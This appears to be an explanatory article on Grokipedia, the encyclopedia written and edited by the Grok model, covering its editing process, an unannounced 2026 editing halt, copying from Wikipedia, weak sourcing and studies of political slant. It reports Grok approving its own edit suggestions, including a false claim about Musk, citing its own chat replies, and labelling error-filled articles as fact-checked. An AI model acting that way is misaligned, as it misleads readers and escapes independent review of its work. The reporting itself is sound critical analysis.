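# Grokipedia and the prospect of partisan AI-written encyclopedias

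## What Grokipedia is and how its articles are written and edited

Grokipedia is an English-language online encyclopedia that launched on 27 October 2025. Grok, a large language model, writes and checks its articles and accepts or rejects proposed changes. A large language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text of its own. Grok belongs to xAI, a company that Elon Musk founded in 2023 and that is now called SpaceXAI. Musk presents the site as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia.

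### Wikipedia, and Musk's quarrel with it

Volunteers write Wikipedia. Almost a million people edit it in a year, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026), and they make about a quarter of a million edits a day, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk’s AI answer to Wikipedia has quietly stopped updating*. Under the site's rules, they have to back their claims with published sources and keep to a "neutral point of view", which means presenting the significant views on a subject fairly and in proportion, without taking sides. A fringe view may therefore get very little room. Every article has a public history of its changes and a talk page where editors argue about the text.

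Anyone may also copy Wikipedia under a Creative Commons licence, which requires them to give credit and to release the result under the same licence. A copy that someone then changes independently of the original is called a fork. Grokipedia is partly a fork of Wikipedia, since many of its articles began as copies of Wikipedia articles.

Musk spoke fondly of Wikipedia on its twentieth anniversary in 2021. A year later he said it was "losing its objectivity", and in 2023 he offered it a billion dollars to rename itself "Dickipedia". In December 2024 he told people to stop donating to what he called "Wokepedia". In January 2025 he made a gesture at Donald Trump's second inauguration that many viewers took for a Nazi salute, and he attacked Wikipedia's description of it.

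The idea for a rival to Wikipedia came from the All-In podcast's conference in September 2025, where Musk explained how Grok uses Wikipedia and other sources to build a fuller knowledge of the world. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, suggested publishing that knowledge as "Grokipedia" and complained that Wikipedia "is so biased, it's a constant war". Musk announced the project soon afterwards but then postponed the launch, saying that xAI first had to "purge out the propaganda".

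Musk argues, roughly, that Wikipedia takes on a liberal outlook from the established news outlets it relies on for facts. Semafor's *Elon Musk launches ‘anti-woke’ online encyclopedia powered by AI* (2025) summarizes his complaint in similar terms, and Musk has called Wikipedia an "extension of legacy media propaganda". He thinks a model that reads Wikipedia together with the rest of the internet should be able to correct the volunteers' errors and fill in what they left out. He promised an encyclopedia more complete and more balanced than Wikipedia, with better use of images and video. He said its goal was "the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth", and described the project as a necessary step towards xAI's aim of "understanding the Universe", a phrase that Engadget's *X's Grokipedia is online after it briefly crashed out* quotes.

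*Elon Musk Launches AI-Powered Grokipedia as Rival to Wikipedia* (Fredly, 2025) reports a post in which Musk wrote that version 1.0 would be ten times better than the launch version, 0.1, though he thought 0.1 was already better than Wikipedia. In November 2025 he said the site had "a long way to go" and that he would rename it Encyclopedia Galactica once it was good enough. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, has called Musk's claims about Wikipedia "factually incorrect". Musk could be right about Wikipedia and still be wrong that a model will do better.

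### Growth and versions

Grokipedia had 885,279 articles the day after its launch, according to Fortune (2025), compared with more than seven million in the English Wikipedia. Musk says programmers told Grok to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and add, modify and delete. By 20 March 2026 the total was 6,092,140, according to the blog Contrapositive Diary, nearly seven times as many in under five months. It was still a little over six million in August, when Renée DiResta of Georgetown University and Ronald Robertson of Stanford examined the site. They report in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (2026) that millions of the minor pages have no visits. The article count is therefore a poor measure of how much people read the site.

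xAI has released three versions. In version 0.1, the one of 27 October 2025, the articles were locked, according to Hart (2025), in *Anyone can try to edit Grokipedia 0.2*. That is a little too simple. PolitiFact noted by 12 November that readers could send in suggestions, though they could not see what Grok had edited, and Gildersleve (2025), in *Grokipedia falls flat, but AI is already rewriting Wikipedia’s future*, described the "suggest an edit" function four days before the next version came out. The logs even contain edits from launch week. So version 0.2, of 21 November 2025, seems to have widened and exposed a process that already existed: anyone with an account could now suggest a change, Grok reviewed the suggestions and carried out those it approved, and a small panel displayed the names of articles with recent edits. Version 0.3 came on 30 September 2026, after a standstill of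 five months.

### The life of an edit

A change to a Grokipedia article begins when a logged-in reader marks a passage and describes the change in a form. The reader cannot edit the text directly. On most Wikipedia pages, the same reader could rewrite the passage and publish the new wording immediately.

The suggestion then enters a queue with the status "in review", and Grok approves or rejects it. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, which collected the site's edits from October 2025 to January 2026, found that the median time to a decision was about three minutes. On Wikipedia, an ordinary edit is published without prior approval. Other people can then review it and undo it, and editors who disagree argue on the talk page under shared rules, which can be slow and bad-tempered. Wikipedia edits are therefore judged by someone other than the person who wrote the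 article, whereas Grok both writes Grokipedia's articles and decides which edits to accept.

If Grok approves a suggested edit, it makes the change itself and the suggestion's status changes to "implemented". This can work well. Prospect's *Elon Musk versus Wikipedia continues an age-old battle over truth* (2025) describes how its writer sent in a correction with a citation, and Grok checked it and corrected the article. If Grok rejects a suggestion, the reader has no editor to appeal to and can only send Grok another one.

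Each Grokipedia article has a public log of suggestions and Grok's decisions on them. But Grok generated the original text in one piece, and there is no record of how it chose its sources or emphasis. Wikipedia keeps every change, some information about who made it, and the arguments about it, so a reader can trace how a sentence got there. DiResta and Robertson point out that Wikipedia also blocks AI submissions, "for better or worse".

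### Grok as its own petitioner

Grok also submits suggestions, under the account names "grok" and "Grok Editor", and then decides whether to accept them. The Tow Center's analysis, which CJR published on 12 February 2026, found that Grok's suggestions rose sharply in December and overtook those from people. They made up more than three quarters of all suggestions. Many seemed to draw on trending topics or the day's news on X, Musk's social network.

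Grok accepted about two thirds of its own suggestions and 70 percent of those from people. One of its rejections reads much like the work of a careful human editor. After Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez declined an interview with the Fox News host Jesse Watters, Grok proposed adding the episode to the article about her, then rejected the addition because it would "dilute focus on notable events with transient social media engagement".

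On 31 January 2026, a day after the US government released a batch of files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, Grok suggested adding to Musk's article that the files had never mentioned Musk. The new batch mentioned him several times. CJR does not report whether Grok approved the suggestion, so the case shows only that a false claim entered the queue. Still, it points to a weakness in having Grok review its own suggestions. Grok has to catch on a second reading an error it missed on the first, whereas it had no part in writing a false suggestion that comes from a person. An acceptance rate of two thirds does not show how often Grok catches its own errors.

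Ryan McGrady, who studies internet platforms at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, told CJR that Grokipedia is "unambiguously one person's encyclopedia project". Outsiders can't see most of Grok's process, so it is unclear how much Musk can affect particular decisions.

### The halt of April 2026

In the summer of 2026, DiResta and Robertson noticed that some suggestions had been "in review" for more than six weeks. They first wondered whether Grok was avoiding sensitive topics. To test this, they suggested an edit nobody could dispute, saying that SpaceX had held its initial public offering on 12 June. That suggestion got stuck too, as did other users' requests for the same update, some of them made the day after the offering.

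The two researchers next looked at many pages at once. Grokipedia publishes no ranking of its most popular articles, so they approximated one with the search box, which returns the most-viewed pages whose titles contain a given word. They searched for each of the 10,000 most common words in the titles of the 5.9 million pages in the site map, which gave them over 300,000 pages. Of these, 34,519 had at least one suggested edit, for a total of 225,496 suggested edits. The sample leans heavily towards well-read articles. This is useful because, if the editing system were still running at a reduced level, its activity would most likely show up in those articles.

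The researchers found no edits approved or rejected in the previous three months. Grok had approved 12 edits to the ChatGPT article on 24 April, the day they were submitted, but every later edit was still pending. Reviews had also stopped on the largest political articles, on both parties, and on the article about a second-division football club, which makes it unlikely that the halt targeted particular topics.

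Grok could have kept rewriting articles unseen while the visible queue was not changing. DiResta and Robertson checked this with the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. About 480 articles had archived copies from both before and after 24 April, and the body text was the same in all of them. If Grok had been changing even one article in a hundred, a random sample of 480 would have had about a 0.8 percent chance (0.99^480) of including none of the changed articles. The archived pages were not a random sample, but archives tend to favour popular pages, so the evidence for a complete freeze is strong.

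Editing stopped in stages. The public feed of live edits was working on 12 January but returned an error page by 5 March. Grok's accounts, which had made 57.8 percent of the requests in the sample, stopped submitting them between March and mid-April. (The Tow Center found a higher share for Grok, but for an earlier period and a different set of pages.) Decisions on everyone else's requests fell to almost none after 25 April. Junk requests do not seem to have caused this. Of the requests, 97 percent were tagged as factual updates, and Grok had approved 76.5 percent of those before the halt. The approval rate is better evidence than the tag, which records only the kind of edit requested and not whether the request is honest.

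By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting. People kept submitting suggestions after April, but at an average of 216 a week, which adds up to only about 3,000 by the date of the article. If both figures cover the same pages, most of the backlog predated the halt, and Grok had been leaving requests unanswered for some time before it stopped altogether. DiResta and Robertson do not discuss this discrepancy.

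They did find an earlier disruption on 14 March, when Grok appears to have rewritten the encyclopedia in bulk. Each suggestion is tied to the exact passage that the reader marked, so the link broke wherever the rewrite replaced that passage. The logging system then relabelled many accepted suggestions as rejected, with the message "Highlighted section not found". For example, the Tow Center's archive lists ten launch-week edits to the article on the actress Prunella Scales as approved. The live site now lists nine of them as rejected, although the article seems to contain what they asked for. If the researchers took their 76.5 percent approval rate from the live log, the relabelling would have lowered it, and Grok's real approval rate was higher.

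More than half of all Grokipedia contributors had suggested only one edit, while 13 heavy users had submitted nearly 40,000, or 42.6 percent of the requests from people. The busiest had submitted more than 8,000, across 4,000 pages. One frequent contributor wrote on X that someone at xAI had acknowledged the problem but could not say when it would end. The company gave no public explanation and did not respond to questions from The Verge, according to The Next Web. Musk had not posted about Grokipedia since February.

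### The restart

Grok began updating articles again in late September 2026. The blogger Camestros Felapton (2026) noticed in *Slopopedia lurches back* that articles now recorded deaths since April, including the actor Sam Neill's, and listed Andy Burnham as prime minister instead of Mayor of Greater Manchester. Errors were still common on less prominent pages.

Version 0.3 arrived in the same week. Its changes are mostly visual, judging by IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site. The old home page had little besides a logo and a search box. The new one displays featured articles as rotating books and popular ones as spines on a shelf, next to a list of the latest edits. A page of live edits is back and shows more edits at a time. Articles have tidier fact tables at the top and closer line spacing, but their style has hardly changed.

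Version 0.3 was still current at the end of November. The fullest look at the restarted site is *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026), published on 2 November. Bill Adair, the journalist who founded PolitiFact and now teaches at Duke University, describes articles that are too long and often out of date. Grokipedia has two about him. One conflates him with a baseball player and manager of the same name who died in 2002. The other is about the right man and is 5,600 words long, compared with 700 on Wikipedia. Adair counted 32 errors in it, about one for every 175 words, although it was labelled as fact-checked by Grok. The Wikipedia article had no errors, but it also had no criticism of his work and dwelt on trivial events at the expense of larger ones. Adair thinks Wikipedia's editors could learn from how well Grok finds details in obscure parts of the internet.

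## What Grokipedia copies from Wikipedia and what it cites

Both of Grokipedia's articles about Adair borrow heavily from Wikipedia's articles on the two men and add details from other websites. Critics call this copying, but the word covers very different practices: reusing an article with the credit that Wikipedia's licence requires, reusing it without credit, and having Grok restate its facts in new words. Restating facts may need no permission, since copyright covers wording rather than facts.

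### Copying with and without credit

At launch, more than half of Grokipedia's articles had a footer that credited Wikipedia and named the Creative Commons licence. Tuquero (2025), in *Musk’s AI-powered Grokipedia*, checked a sample of articles for PolitiFact. The article on "Monday" had the footer, and a plagiarism checker found a 96 percent match with Wikipedia's version. The copying was legitimate, but Wikipedia's article listed 22 references and Grokipedia's listed none, so readers had to go back to Wikipedia to check a statement.

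Musk confirmed on the All-In podcast on 31 October 2025, four days after the launch, that the copying was intentional and gave Grok a first draft to correct and expand. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, did not object to the reuse itself. Its chief product and technology officer told Tuquero that "even Grokipedia needs Wikipedia to exist" and that the foundation expects people to use the content in good faith. But she complained that platforms like Grokipedia take the volunteers' work selectively and filter it through "opaque and unaccountable algorithms".

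Copying without credit is harder to defend. Grokipedia's article on the Mejia Thermal Power Station in West Bengal had the same opening sentences as Wikipedia's, including the slip "Commissioned on 1996". Two writers working independently are unlikely to make the same grammatical mistake. Triedman and Mantzarlis point out in *What did Elon change?* (2025) that Grokipedia's page had no Wikipedia footer. A reader would have taken the text for Grok's own work, and xAI's terms of service placed it under the same licence as the Grok chatbot's output, so the page met neither condition of Wikipedia's licence. One article can't show how common the problem was, but the two researchers found word-for-word copies both with and without the footer.

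Rewriting is more of a grey area. Charlie Savage, a New York Times reporter, found that the article about him had the same essential facts as Wikipedia and his own web pages, with "some light and superficial rewriting". In *Grokipedia’s Politicized Hallucinations (About Me)*, Savage (2026) compares this to a high school student hiding plagiarism. It may be legal, but it bears on Musk's promise of a better encyclopedia, because a text that restates Wikipedia's facts will tend to inherit its omissions and errors.

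### Measuring the similarity

Triedman and Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech tried to measure this across the whole site. Triedman also contracts part-time for Wikimedia Enterprise, but did the study independently. Between 28 and 30 October 2025 they downloaded 883,858 articles, 99.8 percent of the total, and compared them with Wikipedia articles of the same title.

The researchers cut each article into overlapping passages of 250 tokens (words or parts of words). They used a small language model to turn each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity score of two passages is the cosine of the angle between their vectors a and b, a · b / (|a| |b|), which is at most 1. The researchers compared every passage of a Wikipedia article with every passage of its Grokipedia counterpart and used the closest match, so moving a section does not lower the score.

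The 56 percent of articles under Wikipedia's licence had a mean similarity to Wikipedia of 0.90, and the rest had 0.77. On 2,056 topics that Wikipedia lists as controversial, the mean was 0.73, compared with 0.82 for other articles. About 93 percent of the controversial articles lacked Wikipedia's licence. The paper compares this with 56 percent for the whole site, but that is the share of articles with the licence. The share without it is 44 percent, so the contrast is larger than the paper suggests. *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (Yasseri and Mohammadi, 2025) also found one group of articles close to Wikipedia and another that diverges from it.

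Two people who wrote independently about the same power station would score well above zero, so a score of 0.77 does not mean that Grok copied 77 percent of the text. The mean for the unlicensed articles is therefore weak evidence of copying. The shared typo is much stronger evidence, but only for the one article in which it appears.

A high score can also mislead, because an article that scores 0.95 could still contain a small, politically important change. Suppose a 250-token passage describes a minister's trial, and Grok changes "acquitted" to "convicted". Nearly all of the wording, including the names, dates and court, stays the same, so the vector hardly moves and the score remains close to 1, although the verdict is reversed. Triedman and Mantzarlis acknowledge that their measure can miss a single changed word or a switch from the active to the passive voice.

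### What Grok rewrites and what it keeps

In a random sample of 30,000 Grokipedia articles, those in Wikipedia's highest quality classes were the most likely to lack Wikipedia's licence, while stubs and other weak articles usually kept it. Most articles on science, technology and sport had the licence, but most on biography, politics, history and religion did not. This pattern is odd for a project meant to repair Wikipedia, since stubs have the most to gain from a rewrite. xAI may have cared most about the subjects on which Musk thinks Wikipedia is biased, which would better explain the pattern, but this is a guess about motive.

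Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, found a related pattern in their own copy of the launch version using logistic regression, which estimates how each feature of a page changes the odds of an outcome while the other features stay fixed. Popularity best predicted whether Grokipedia had a page at all, with an estimated chance of 0.5 percent for pages with few views and 83 percent for those with the most. The number of references best predicted whether Grok rewrote a page. Grok was also more likely to rewrite pages whose editors had recently undone one another's changes, and less likely to rewrite very popular ones.

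Hadad and colleagues counted a page as rewritten if it lacked the Wikipedia footer, so the Mejia article would count as rewritten even though it contains sentences copied word for word. Their results therefore show which pages appeared without Wikipedia's licence.

To see what Grok keeps when it rewrites Wikipedia, researchers compared 395 widely read pages on US politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories. Software reduced the sentences to links between actors and marked each link as supportive, hostile or neutral. For example, a sentence reporting that Senator Mark Kelly had credited Donald Trump with helping to bring about a deal between Israel and Hamas became a supportive link from Kelly to Trump. The networks from the two encyclopedias were very similar, and for more than three quarters of the actors the balance of support and hostility barely differed. So Grok seems to keep most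 of Wikipedia's account of who did what to whom. But the links do not record adjectives, sources or the order in which an article presents information, and an author could slant a text heavily by changing only those.

The openings of articles differed more. A language model labelled whether each sentence praised its subject and whether it dwelt on controversy. In US politics, the correlation between the two encyclopedias was 0.47 for praise and 0.41 for controversy, compared with 0.65 for both in geopolitics. Grokipedia's openings were more flattering, and dwelt less on controversy, for Trump, Marjorie Taylor Greene, Marco Rubio, Pete Hegseth, Steve Bannon and Project 2025, a conservative programme for government. Hadad and colleagues treat these pages as exceptions to a general similarity, but correlations below 0.5 are weak support for that view. They did not check accuracy, so some of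 the gap could come from Wikipedia openings that are too harsh. Triedman and Mantzarlis noticed that Grokipedia gave controversies more prominence than Wikipedia did in its articles on two politicians of the left, Keir Starmer and Pramila Jayapal, though they picked those two because the texts differed so much.

Both studies describe version 0.1, and Grok has since rewritten articles in bulk. Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert (2026) judge in *Epistemic Substitution* that later versions take less text directly from Wikipedia. The 56 percent figure is for launch week, and the share is probably lower now.

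### What Grokipedia cites

At launch, Grokipedia's articles had about twice as many citations as Wikipedia's. The two encyclopedias shared 57 of their 100 most-cited websites.

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations of "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations of "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles with at least one "blacklisted" source | 0.6% | 5.5% |
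| The same, for articles without Wikipedia's licence | 0.9% | 11.7% |
| Citations of sites with an independent score of 0.6 or more | 27.4% | 21.3% |

All but the last row use a list maintained by Wikipedia's editors, which rates 880 sources they have often argued about. The list itself is disputed. Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia and now one of its main critics, complains in *Grokipedia*, a review from launch week, that Wikipedia keeps out most ordinary conservative outlets, even as sources for what conservatives think. DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* says he has also argued that Wikipedia should treat The Epoch Times, a right-wing newspaper, as reliable. Whether or not Sanger is right, Wikipedia's editors choose their citations with this list in mind, so Wikipedia is bound to score well on it.

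The last row is a fairer test. It uses scores from 0 to 1 that other researchers made by combining several sets of expert ratings of news sites. By these scores, Grokipedia's share of well-rated sources is 22 percent below Wikipedia's, compared with 39 percent below by Wikipedia's own list. Neither set of ratings covers most of the citations in either encyclopedia.

The difference in citation counts also distorts the comparison. An article with twice as many citations has more chances to include a bad one, so counting articles with a blacklisted source makes Grok's sourcing look worse than it is. Reliable sources made up 7.7 percent of Grokipedia's citations and 12.7 percent of Wikipedia's, but Grokipedia had nearly twice as many citations, so it cited a somewhat larger number of reliable sources, along with a great many weaker ones.

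Some of Grokipedia's sources were very weak. It cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while Wikipedia's matching articles cited neither. These are a tiny part of about 40 million citations, but xAI could have excluded Stormfront with one line of code. An article about a conspiracy theory may need to cite the people who spread it. Grokipedia's article on the "Clinton body count", the theory that Bill and Hillary Clinton have had associates killed, attributed its claims to InfoWars by name but did not warn readers about the site's record.

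Some citations led back to Grok. The article on Guy Verhofstadt, a former prime minister of Belgium, mentioned a 1999 food contamination scandal that had damaged public trust. Its source was a conversation on X in which a user had asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on Verhofstadt. Grok's reply included the scandal and ended by describing the dirt as "some solid, some speculative". Citing that reply created a citation loop, in which a claim appears to gain support from a source with the same origin. The scandal did happen, but a reader who follows the citation finds only an earlier answer from Grok. Triedman and Mantzarlis counted 1,050 citations of shared Grok conversations, roughly one in 40,000 citations, so direct loops of this kind were rare. A longer loop, through a website that repeats Grok's text or a chatbot that cites Grokipedia, would be much harder to find.

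Mehdizadeh and colleagues compared the kinds of sources the two encyclopedias cite. In September 2026 they collected 1,000 of the most-edited Wikipedia articles and their Grokipedia counterparts, and had a language model sort the nearly 600,000 citations into eight categories. News made up 43.5 percent of citations on Wikipedia and 30.9 percent on Grokipedia. Academic work made up about 27 percent on Wikipedia and 10 percent on Grokipedia, and this gap appeared in every subject area. Grokipedia's share of citations to think tanks and campaigning organizations was 2.7 times Wikipedia's, and its share to user-generated content, such as posts and personal blogs, was 4.9 times Wikipedia's. Human coders often disagreed on the hard cases, so the distinction between news and opinion is not very reliable.

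The study of the launch version seems to contradict this because it counted web addresses. It found 19 academic websites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited and only two among Wikipedia's, but a scholarly book that Wikipedia cites through Google Books has a Google address. Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified the book itself, and about a tenth of Wikipedia's citations in their sample were links to books on Google Books or the Internet Archive. They also found fewer citations per article on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, 258 against 337, probably because volunteers have worked longest on the most-edited articles and filled them with references. The eight categories don't measure quality, and a census is a better source for a town's population than most journal articles. They do show that Grokipedia cites campaigners and private individuals more often than Wikipedia does, and scholars less often.

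### Accuracy

These counts don't measure whether a source supports the sentence it is cited for. Tuquero found that what Grok had added to the text copied from Wikipedia often had no citation, or one that did not support it. In the article on the Canadian singer Feist, Grok had added that her father died in May 2021. The date may be correct, but the citation led to a Vice ranking of Canadian indie rock songs from 2017, when he was still alive.

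PolitiFact made a mistake of its own in the same article. It faulted Grokipedia for writing that physics is traditionally the first award presented at the Nobel ceremony, saying the medicine prize comes first. Caulfield showed in *We're not taking the fact-checking powers of AI seriously enough* that the committees announce the medicine prize first, but physics is the first award presented at the ceremony. PolitiFact removed the example on 5 December 2025.

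Caulfield, who teaches students how to check facts and thinks Grokipedia is "ridiculous", argues that people who call every AI error a hallucination stop looking for its cause. In his experience, most such errors come from merging two different things or trusting a bad source. Adair's count fits this, since only seven of the 32 errors in the article on his career were inventions, including an award from Manhattan College that he never won. The article that called him a baseball manager had merged two different people. Sanger found both invention and bad sourcing in the article about himself. Grok had invented a claim that his family was only nominally religious, but it had taken the false story that he opposed open editing on Wikipedia from bad journalism. If Caulfield is right, Grokipedia's reliance on weak sources is one cause of its factual errors.

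People who review their own entries can spot errors that no outsider would notice, but there are few such reviewers. *LLMpedia* (2026) reports a broader test, in which researchers checked individual claims from Grokipedia and from an encyclopedia they had generated with a language model. Grokipedia's wording was closer to Wikipedia's, but its rate of false claims was more than twice the other encyclopedia's. Its share of true claims was 6.9 percentage points lower when checked against Wikipedia and 2.9 points lower when checked against the web. The web comparison is probably fairer, because a true claim may be missing from Wikipedia. The researchers had an interest in the result, since they made the other encyclopedia.

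Grokipedia has some advantages over Wikipedia. Adair, who would give Grok's prose a D, says that it adds context Wikipedia often lacks and can bring balance to articles that need it. His own Grokipedia entry, for instance, has a section on criticism, which his Wikipedia entry lacks. Sanger gave the article about himself a C. It summarized his dissertation three times, but he thought that the freedom to use many kinds of sources had made its detail richer and more relevant. Grokipedia's looser sourcing, which allowed citations to Stormfront, also lets it include facts that Wikipedia's rules keep out.

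Sanger also had ChatGPT rate the introductions of articles on 11 disputed topics from 1 (neutral) to 5 (most biased). Wikipedia averaged 3.5 and Grokipedia 2.1. He warned that this was not a scientific study and that he had originally chosen the topics to illustrate Wikipedia's bias. His definition of neutrality matters even more than the choice of topics, because it counts any definite position on a publicly disputed question as bias. Wikipedia's introduction to alternative medicine therefore got the worst possible score for describing it as pseudoscience.

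## Whether Grokipedia's articles lean to the right

Sanger's scores depended on what he counted as neutral, and any claim about Grokipedia's politics likewise depends on what the person making it counts as neutral. Slant is a systematic tilt in how a text treats one political side, measured against a stated standard or another text. People who say Grokipedia has a right-wing slant may mean that its articles are further right than Wikipedia's, that they depart from neutrality, or that someone at xAI steered them to the right.

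Each of these claims needs its own evidence. To show that Grokipedia is to the right of Wikipedia, researchers have to apply one measure to many pairs of articles, chosen without regard to the likely result. To show that it departs from neutrality, they need a standard that people on both sides could accept. To show that people at xAI steered it, they need instructions, training records or testimony, or at least a pattern that is hard to explain otherwise, such as unusually favorable treatment of Musk's allies. An encyclopedia to the right of Wikipedia could be neutral if Wikipedia is far enough to the left. An encyclopedia could also lean without anyone intending it, since a language model picks up leanings from its training texts.

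### What reviewers found in single articles

Wired criticized Grokipedia on launch day, 27 October 2025, for suggesting that social media may be fuelling a rise in the number of transgender people, and for claiming that pornography had worsened the AIDS epidemic. The lines about pornography seem to have since disappeared, according to the Irish news site The Journal. The next day, Time wrote that Grokipedia's entry on Musk sometimes described him "in rapturous terms" and played down or left out several controversies. The New World quotes the entry's claim that his public persona "blends innovative visionary with irreverent provocateur".

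The most serious charges came in November 2025. The Guardian's *White nationalist talking points and racial pseudoscience*, published on 17 November, discusses William Luther Pierce, whose novel *The Turner Diaries* promotes a race war. Grokipedia described the book's critics as institutions "prone to framing such texts through lenses of hate". On 20 November, NBC News reported that Wikipedia's article on Adolf Hitler mentioned the Holocaust in its first paragraph, while Grokipedia's first mentioned it after 13,000 words. On 26 November, The Intercept (2025) reported that Grokipedia's article on Alternative for Germany, a far-right party, had a section called "Media Portrayals and Alleged Bias", in which Grok wrote that German broadcasters called the party extremist "while downplaying policy achievements".

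The passage on *The Turner Diaries* is good evidence that the article isn't neutral, even without a comparison with Wikipedia, because it dismisses the novel's critics in the encyclopedia's own voice. The articles on the storming of the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 are harder to judge. According to The Wikipedian's *The World According to Grok*, Wikipedia calls the event an "attack" and an "insurrection", while Grokipedia mostly uses "riot" and "incursion" and dwells on security failures. Grokipedia is clearly to the right of Wikipedia here, but Americans disagree about which words are fair.

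Reviewers chose articles where they expected to find faults, so we can't tell from their examples how common those faults are. Also, most of the reviewers read version 0.1, which Grok has since rewritten.

### Wikipedia's own slant

Musk defends Grokipedia by arguing that Wikipedia leans left. Quillette (2026) quotes him calling it "extremely left-biased" and "controlled by far-left activists". If Wikipedia does lean left, an encyclopedia to its right may correct for that bias.

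Research from before Grokipedia's launch gives this some support. Greenstein and Zhu (2012) found a modest slant to the left in Wikipedia's early years that weakened over time, according to Mohammadi and Yasseri's *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles* (2026). The German broadcaster DW reports that in 2024 David Rozado of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, found that Wikipedia was more likely to attach negative sentiment to right-leaning terms than to left-leaning ones. But a fair article about someone who behaved badly could also score as negative. A mild lean to the left still seems likely, though neither study comes close to showing that far-left activists control Wikipedia.

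Even so, the defence holds only if Grokipedia's articles are closer to neutral than Wikipedia's. An encyclopedia that moves right to correct a lean in Wikipedia can go too far, or move right on subjects where Wikipedia had no lean.

### Measuring the distance from Wikipedia

In *Is Grokipedia Right-Leaning?*, Eibl, Coppolillo and colleagues (2026) compared six pairs of articles, on abortion, cannabis legalization, climate change, gender identity, gun control and immigration. They scored every sentence from 0 (furthest left) to 1 (furthest right), using a model trained on about 360,000 newspaper articles to tell left-leaning text from right-leaning text. Most articles in both encyclopedias scored as left-leaning, but Grokipedia's average was further right on all six topics. On gun control and cannabis, Grokipedia's average was about 0.6. The difference between the encyclopedias was statistically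 significant on every topic except abortion and cannabis.

Grokipedia also placed right-leaning sentences higher up in its articles. Readers see about 18 percent of the words on an average web page, so the researchers looked at the first 18 percent of each article. In that portion, the two encyclopedias gave similar prominence to left-leaning sentences but differed much more in the prominence they gave to right-leaning ones.

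Six pairs are very few, and the classifier often seems to respond to a sentence's topic. It labelled a Grokipedia sentence about the Sandy Hook school shooting as left-leaning, and one about the Czech Republic's constitutional right to armed self-defence as right-leaning, though both mostly report events. The finding that both encyclopedias lean left is weak because an article on climate change, for example, may score as left-leaning simply for covering a topic that left-leaning newspapers cover. The comparison between the encyclopedias is more reliable because they cover the same subjects and any constant error affects both.

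In a May 2026 paper in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, Mohammadi and Yasseri used a far larger sample but looked only at the articles' sources. They matched 17,790 of the 20,000 most-edited Wikipedia articles with their Grokipedia counterparts, as they stood in November 2025. Each news outlet had a political score based on who shares it on social media. The researchers averaged the scores of the outlets each article cited, then subtracted Wikipedia's average from Grokipedia's.

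In about a third of the pairs, the articles were very similar and the sources barely changed. In the other two thirds, the sources moved right on average, most strongly in articles on religion, history, and literature and art. The sources in many articles moved left, however, and the outlets that Grokipedia cited most were still mainly left-leaning. Politics was not among the subjects where the sources moved furthest right, although Triedman and Mantzarlis found that articles on elected officials differ more from Wikipedia than most.

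This measure counts a citation of a left-leaning outlet as left-leaning even when Grok uses it to criticize the outlet. The article on Alternative for Germany, for example, discussed the public broadcasters to accuse them of bias. The scores also cover only widely shared news outlets, and news supplied less than a third of Grokipedia's citations in the sample that Mehdizadeh and colleagues studied.

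### A wider gap between the parties

The newest measurement complicates the idea that Grokipedia's articles simply move to the right. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared biographies of Democratic and Republican politicians, 1,162 in February 2026 and 1,614 on 8 November, five days after the midterm elections. For each sentence, a classifier estimated the probability that the sentence's author supports conservatives and the probability that the author supports liberals. A biography's lean is the average of the first probability minus the average of the second.

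In February, 89 percent of Republican biographies leaned further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, by 0.126 on average. Democratic biographies shifted by only 0.001 on average, because conservative-sounding and liberal-sounding sentences had both become more common by almost the same amount. The results for the same politicians were nearly identical in November, despite the bulk rewrite in March.

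For 1,022 politicians, the researchers also had a score based on votes in Congress, which runs from about −1 for the most liberal to 1 for the most conservative. As that score rises, Grokipedia's lean increases about twice as steeply as Wikipedia's (0.437 against 0.210 per unit). The move from Wikipedia to Grokipedia is roughly

shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × voting score.

A conservative with a score of 0.5 moves right by about 0.18, and a liberal with a score of −0.5 moves left by about 0.05. The shift changes direction at a score of about −0.3, so moderate Democrats move right too. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum and does not favour a party. Their equation does show stretching, but it also includes a rightward shift of 0.067 at the middle of the voting scale, which is why the conservative in this example moves nearly four times as far as the liberal.

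The researchers acknowledge that the classifier can't distinguish text that takes a side from text that describes one. Wikipedia says that Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio, signed a law against most abortions in 2019. Grokipedia adds that he was "a longstanding pro-life advocate", and the estimated probability of a conservative author rises from almost 0 to almost 1. The description may be accurate, though "pro-life" is the term that opponents of abortion use for themselves. In a separate count that used no language model, phrases typical of Republican speeches in Congress were more common in Grokipedia's biographies of Republicans than in Wikipedia's, but no more common in its biographies of Democrats.

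### Ratings for neutrality

These studies use Wikipedia as the baseline for judging Grokipedia, but Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, tried to measure neutrality directly. On 26 March 2026, when Grokipedia was at version 0.2, they collected articles on 1,394 members of government from 145 countries. Four language models served as judges, namely Grok, Anthropic's Claude, and models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral. The prompt defined neutrality much as Wikipedia's own rule does. Each judge rated each article from −2 (strongly biased against the politician) to +2 (strongly biased in favour).

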